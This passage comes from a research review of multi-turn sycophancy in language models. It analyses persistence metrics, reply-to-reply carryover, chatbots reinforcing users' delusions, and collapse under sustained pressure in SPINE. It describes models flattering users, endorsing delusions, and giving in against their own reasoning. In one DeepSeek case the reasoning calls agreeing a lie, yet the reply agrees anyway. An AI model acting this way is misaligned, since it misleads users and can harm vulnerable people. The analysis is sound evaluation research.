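Some of the difference must come from the choice of conversations, since Lee's history plainly needed correcting, whereas only an unknown share of Anthropic's conversations did. Still, Haiku 4.5 scored much higher on the same test, which suggests that Opus 4.5 missed some real lapses.

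The grading standards also differ. Nicholls and colleagues' coders gave credit for concern, calming language and referrals, as well as for challenging the delusion. A model could score fairly high on safety by urging Lee to see a doctor, even if it retracted nothing, whereas a model can't correct flattery without disappointing the user.

Severity probably matters most. Lee's messages contain textbook signs of psychosis, and Opus 4.5 handled obvious signs better than subtle ones even without a conversation history. It immediately recognised incoherent speech as a possible symptom, but answered equivocally when Lee said he was in love with it. Its 91% score on Anthropic's suicide and self-harm test is consistent with this, since that test also used prefilling and the danger was easier to see.

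*DelusionEval* found a similar pattern in a later Claude model. Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions in 12.3% of its replies, compared with 85.4% in the original conversations. The rate of warmly affirming the user fell much less, from 97.9% to 73.8%. Some of that affirmation was deserved (one user had just reached 30 days sober), so the rate isn't a pure measure of flattery, but the results still suggest that Claude stops endorsing delusions much more readily than it stops praising users.

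If severity is the main cause, Opus 4.5 can correct itself but mostly does so when the conversation looks dangerous. Researchers could check this by writing a second 116-turn history in which the assistant overpraises an ordinary business plan. The same coders would then judge whether Opus 4.5 takes back what the assistant said earlier in each history.

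## How far one sycophantic reply predicts the next

Some researchers have measured how much sycophancy carries over from one reply to the next by following models over many replies, rather than prefilling a conversation and grading the next reply. Their figures range from almost no effect to a persistence rate of nearly 80%, largely because they counted different things.

### What the 78.5% persistence rate measures

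The 78.5% figure comes from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. Each model answered 500 maths and 500 medical questions. The researchers then challenged each answer with four rebuttals of increasing strength. The first only contradicted the model, the second added a claim of expertise, the third an argument, and the fourth a citation with an abstract. A reply counted as sycophantic if it changed the answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

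A chain of four replies counted as persistent if the model's behaviour changed at most once. With S for a sycophantic reply and F for a firm one, 8 of the 16 possible chains qualify:

| Pattern | Chains that count as persistent |
|---|---|
| No change | SSSS, FFFF |
| Gives in, then holds firm | SFFF, SSFF, SSSF |
| Holds firm, then gives in | FSSS, FFSS, FFFS |

If every reply were a coin toss, half of all chains would qualify, which matches the 50% baseline that Fanous and colleagues used. The qualifying chains include SFFF, in which the model gives in once and then recovers by holding firm three times, and FFFF, in which it never gives in. The paper reports 15,345 replies and 3,836 chains, almost exactly four replies per chain, so its count evidently includes such chains. SSFS doesn't qualify, even though three of its four replies are sycophantic.

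The coin-toss baseline is also too low, because models find some questions easier than others. Suppose a model gives in to 90% of rebuttals on six out of ten questions and to 10% on the rest, and no reply influences the next. It would be sycophantic 58% of the time, the same overall rate as in *SycEval*, and 82% of its chains would count as persistent. So a persistence rate of 78.5% is possible without any carryover between replies.

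One of the paper's own comparisons supports this. The persistence rate was 77.7% for the half of the rebuttals that were standalone messages outside the original conversation and 79.3% for those inside it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *FIGS* goes further and describes every *SycEval* test as a single rebuttal. If so, the model never saw its answers to the weaker rebuttals, and the 78.5% would measure how similarly a model responds to four versions of one challenge.

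In about three-quarters of the replies scored as sycophantic, the model changed a wrong answer to the right one after a rebuttal argued for it. Some of these changes may have been compliance, but the score can't distinguish that from accepting a good correction. *FIGS* repeated the test on a newer model, and the results also depended heavily on the grader. GPT-4o flagged 93 of 400 replies to the strongest rebuttal as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40 of the same replies.

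### Carryover from one reply to the next

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured carryover more directly in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They asked three open models (8 to 20 billion parameters) a series of trivia questions. In one set, the user claimed expertise, gave a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed. The researchers used key phrases to label each reply as sycophantic or not, then counted how often each kind followed the other.

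They treated the conversation as a two-state Markov chain, a simple statistical model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. Averaged across the three models, the chances were:

| Previous reply | Next reply sycophantic | Next reply sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 25% | 75% |
| Sound | 11% | 89% |

Simhi and colleagues summarise such a table by its trace, the sum of the two chances of staying in the same state. Here the trace is 0.25 + 0.89 = 1.14. If the previous reply made no difference, the two rows would be identical and the trace would be 1, however sycophantic the model was. The excess of 0.14 equals the difference between 25% and 11%.

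In these conversations, a sycophantic reply therefore more than doubles the chance of another, but three times out of four the next reply is sound. The average run of sycophantic replies lasts 1.3 replies (1 ÷ 0.75). After a single lapse, the chance of sycophancy falls quickly toward the chain's long-run rate of about 13%, from 25% at the next reply to 14.5% at the second and 13% at the third. The actual decline is probably a little slower, because Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three steps back also had a small influence. These models resemble the second imaginary model of the first section, which lapsed fairly often but recovered quickly.

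However, a model can easily stop being sycophantic here because each question is new. A model that has just agreed that LAN stands for "Linear Access Node" can answer the next question correctly without retracting anything, whereas the bakery model would have to contradict its own forecast. Labeling errors could also hide some carryover. The labels were wrong about 6.5% of the time on average, and when only 13% of replies are sycophantic, a few replies wrongly labeled sycophantic can break up real runs.

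Carryover was stronger in a second set of questions, where the user gave the right answer but said they were usually wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it went along with the user's self-doubt and failed to confirm the answer. Models gave such replies 55% of the time after a sycophantic reply and 23% of the time after a sound one.

Simhi and colleagues also tested two commercial models. When the user was wrong, the trace was 1.05 for GPT-5 and 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5, which means Opus 4.5 showed no carryover. But when the user was right but unsure, Opus 4.5's trace was 1.40, higher than the open models' average. Even within trivia questions, a model's persistence evidently varies with whether the user is right.

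### The link to internal representations

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as directions in space. Simhi and colleagues recorded these lists at the start of each answer and measured the angle between the average direction for sycophantic replies and the average for sound ones. They did the same for refusals and factual errors. Across three models and six sets of questions, wider angles went with higher traces (a correlation of 0.78). They call this a geometric trap, in which the distance between the two states makes it hard for the model to leave the one it is in.

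The correlation is weaker evidence about sycophancy than it looks. Much of it comes from differences between types of behaviour, since refusals have wider angles and stronger carryover than factual errors. Also, when the user was wrong and a model switched between sycophantic and sound replies, its internal state moved by almost the full angle, with no sign of being held back.

Shuffling the questions so that the topic kept changing left the angles about the same but lowered the average trace across all six sets from 1.31 to 1.06. This casts further doubt on the trap, because a wide angle can't be enough to make a model persist in a behavior if changing the topic stops it. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish a cause.

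### Are neighbouring questions simply alike?

A simpler explanation for the carryover is that Simhi and colleagues grouped similar questions together. A model that knows little about African geography might accept three wrong answers in a row about African countries, even if it would have accepted each one when asked separately. Shuffling the questions doesn't rule this out. When the user was wrong, shuffling reduced the measured carryover from 1.14 to 1.06, but that drop would occur whether shuffling weakened the influence of earlier replies or just separated the difficult questions.

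A better test keeps the question fixed. The researchers reduced the pool to 200 questions so that the same ones came up in many conversations, then selected those that Llama-3.1-8B had answered both after a sycophantic reply and after a sound one. When the user was wrong, the trace was still 1.13. (The row labels in the published table appear to be swapped, but this does not affect the trace.) The chance of a sycophantic reply therefore still differed by about 13 percentage points depending on the previous reply, so similarity between questions probably explains little of the original 14.

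The repeated questions also show that the effect is limited, since Llama responded to most of them the same way whatever had come before. The models always chose the most probable next word, so the answer to the same question could change only if the earlier conversation differed. Llama gave both sycophantic and sound answers to 16% of the repeated questions when topics were consistent and to 9% when the researchers shuffled the topics.

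The researchers didn't control whether the earlier reply was sycophantic, so this still isn't a full experiment. A sycophantic reply may follow several other sycophantic ones, or a question that differs in some relevant way from those that get sound replies. Prefilling the same conversation twice, once with a sycophantic earlier reply and once with a sound one, would isolate the effect of that reply.

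### Longer-lasting effects in delusional conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that encourage a model to stay in character much more than trivia questions do. It analysed 390,447 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion.

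Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades over time. The model includes influence from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to its own later messages. These effects add up when new delusional messages arrive before the influence of earlier ones has faded.

The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest of the four paths on average, at 1.09 log-odds, compared with 0.24 to 0.39 for the other three. An increase of 1.09 in log-odds roughly triples the odds. For a typical participant, that would raise the fitted chance of a delusional chatbot message from about 7%, when no earlier message raises it, to about 19%. For a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's earlier messages multiplied the odds by more than seven, which would raise the same 7% to at least 36%.

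The influence of one delusional chatbot message on the chatbot's later messages halved after about 2.5 further chatbot messages. But because the effects accumulate, a high level of influence tended to last much longer and was still detectable 17 chatbot messages later. The user's influence on the chatbot was initially more than four times as strong in log-odds, but it halved in less than one chatbot reply. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user sets it going.

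In the trivia experiment, the rise from 11% to 25% multiplies the odds by 2.7, so the two studies find effects of similar size. However, one measures the effect of a single previous reply and the other the accumulated influence of many. The comparison shows how a modest effect can matter a lot when a conversation stays on one subject for hundreds of messages.

The evidence is observational, however. A chatbot's delusional message may predict the next one without causing it, because both are about the same theory. The labelling could also strengthen the association, since the language model was given the three preceding messages when it judged each one and may have carried its own mistakes forward. The participants are also far from typical, as they had experienced severe delusions and donated their chats to research on harm. Ten mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the models used by the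 other eight are unknown, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

Mehta and colleagues rule out an experiment on users as unethical. But researchers could test how the chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones without involving anyone new, by applying Li and colleagues' placeholder method to the donated conversations.

### Sustained pressure

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against a user who never stops arguing. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, reading each reply and choosing from 24 tactics, such as citing a trusted source or sounding hurt. The test used 100 questions with a false belief built in and 100 based on a stereotype. A run ended after 25 replies, or earlier if the model collapsed, meaning it stated the false belief or stereotype as generally true.

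| Model | False belief, within 5 replies | Within 25 | Stereotype, within 5 replies | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

(The false-belief columns include 2–8% of runs in which the first answer already lacked the correct position. Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which could have affected its own score.)

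A five-reply test would have missed many of these failures. *FIGS* likewise found that 94% of the sycophancy failures its judge quoted came after the first reply, and 57–63% came in the last two of five replies. However, the judge quoted the clearest failure, which was not always the first.

A collapsed run stays in the count, so the total can only rise. A rising total therefore doesn't mean that models keep getting weaker. On the false-belief questions, Sonnet 5 was still holding firm in 58 runs after five replies, and 20 of those collapsed in the next five. After fifteen replies it was holding firm in 30, and only 2 collapsed in the next five. The other three models' remaining runs were most likely to collapse between replies 6 and 10. Collapses presumably become rarer because models give way early on the questions where they are easiest to sway.

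*SPINE* therefore measures onset under pressure and can't show whether a model would recover from a collapse. It does have some evidence about smaller lapses, which Tang and colleagues call soft caves, where the model mostly validates the user and leaves out the correct fact but doesn't quite assert the false one. On the false-belief questions, 21 of Sonnet 5's 26 runs without a collapse contained at least one soft cave, as did 21 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 35. Tang and colleagues found that a weakening position didn't reliably predict a later collapse, and that the models that resisted pressure best were also more likely to return to the correct position after a soft cave.

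In an older test, described in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) gave models a position to defend in a debate and had the user repeat the same objection after every reply, even after the model had changed sides. They recorded when a model first abandoned its position and how often it switched sides over five replies. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, switched an average of 2.6 times out of a possible four. Choosing a side at random for each reply would average two switches, so after giving in, this model was more likely than not to return to its original position. GPT-4o averaged only 0.08 switches because it usually held its position throughout.

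The user's latest message can matter as much as the model's earlier replies. In *SPINE*, the model's position weakened in 44% of replies to emotional appeals, compared with 22% of replies to plain disagreement. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that users have a strong but brief influence. However, the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

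### Giving in while knowing the answer

Tang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before they reply. In 50–89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and the type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position. The figure was lowest for Sonnet 5 on false beliefs (50%) and highest for the small open model Olmo3-7b-Think on stereotypes (89%). Gemini and DeepSeek were between 83% and 87% on both types of question. The analysis leaves out GPT-5.6 Terra because its reasoning isn't visible.

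In one run, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and kept saying so until its twelfth reply, when it agreed with the user. In its reasoning, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply contained none. A model like this doesn't need to learn anything new to correct itself. Aquilina and colleagues similarly found that models recognised users' distress without acting on it.

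*SPINE* could test whether a model corrects itself after a collapse by continuing each run for ten more replies. In half of the runs, the user would keep pressing the false belief, and in the other half they would move on to a practical question that depends on it. If models recovered only when the user moved on, the user's pressure would be keeping the sycophancy going. If they recovered in neither case, their own earlier agreement would be the more likely cause.
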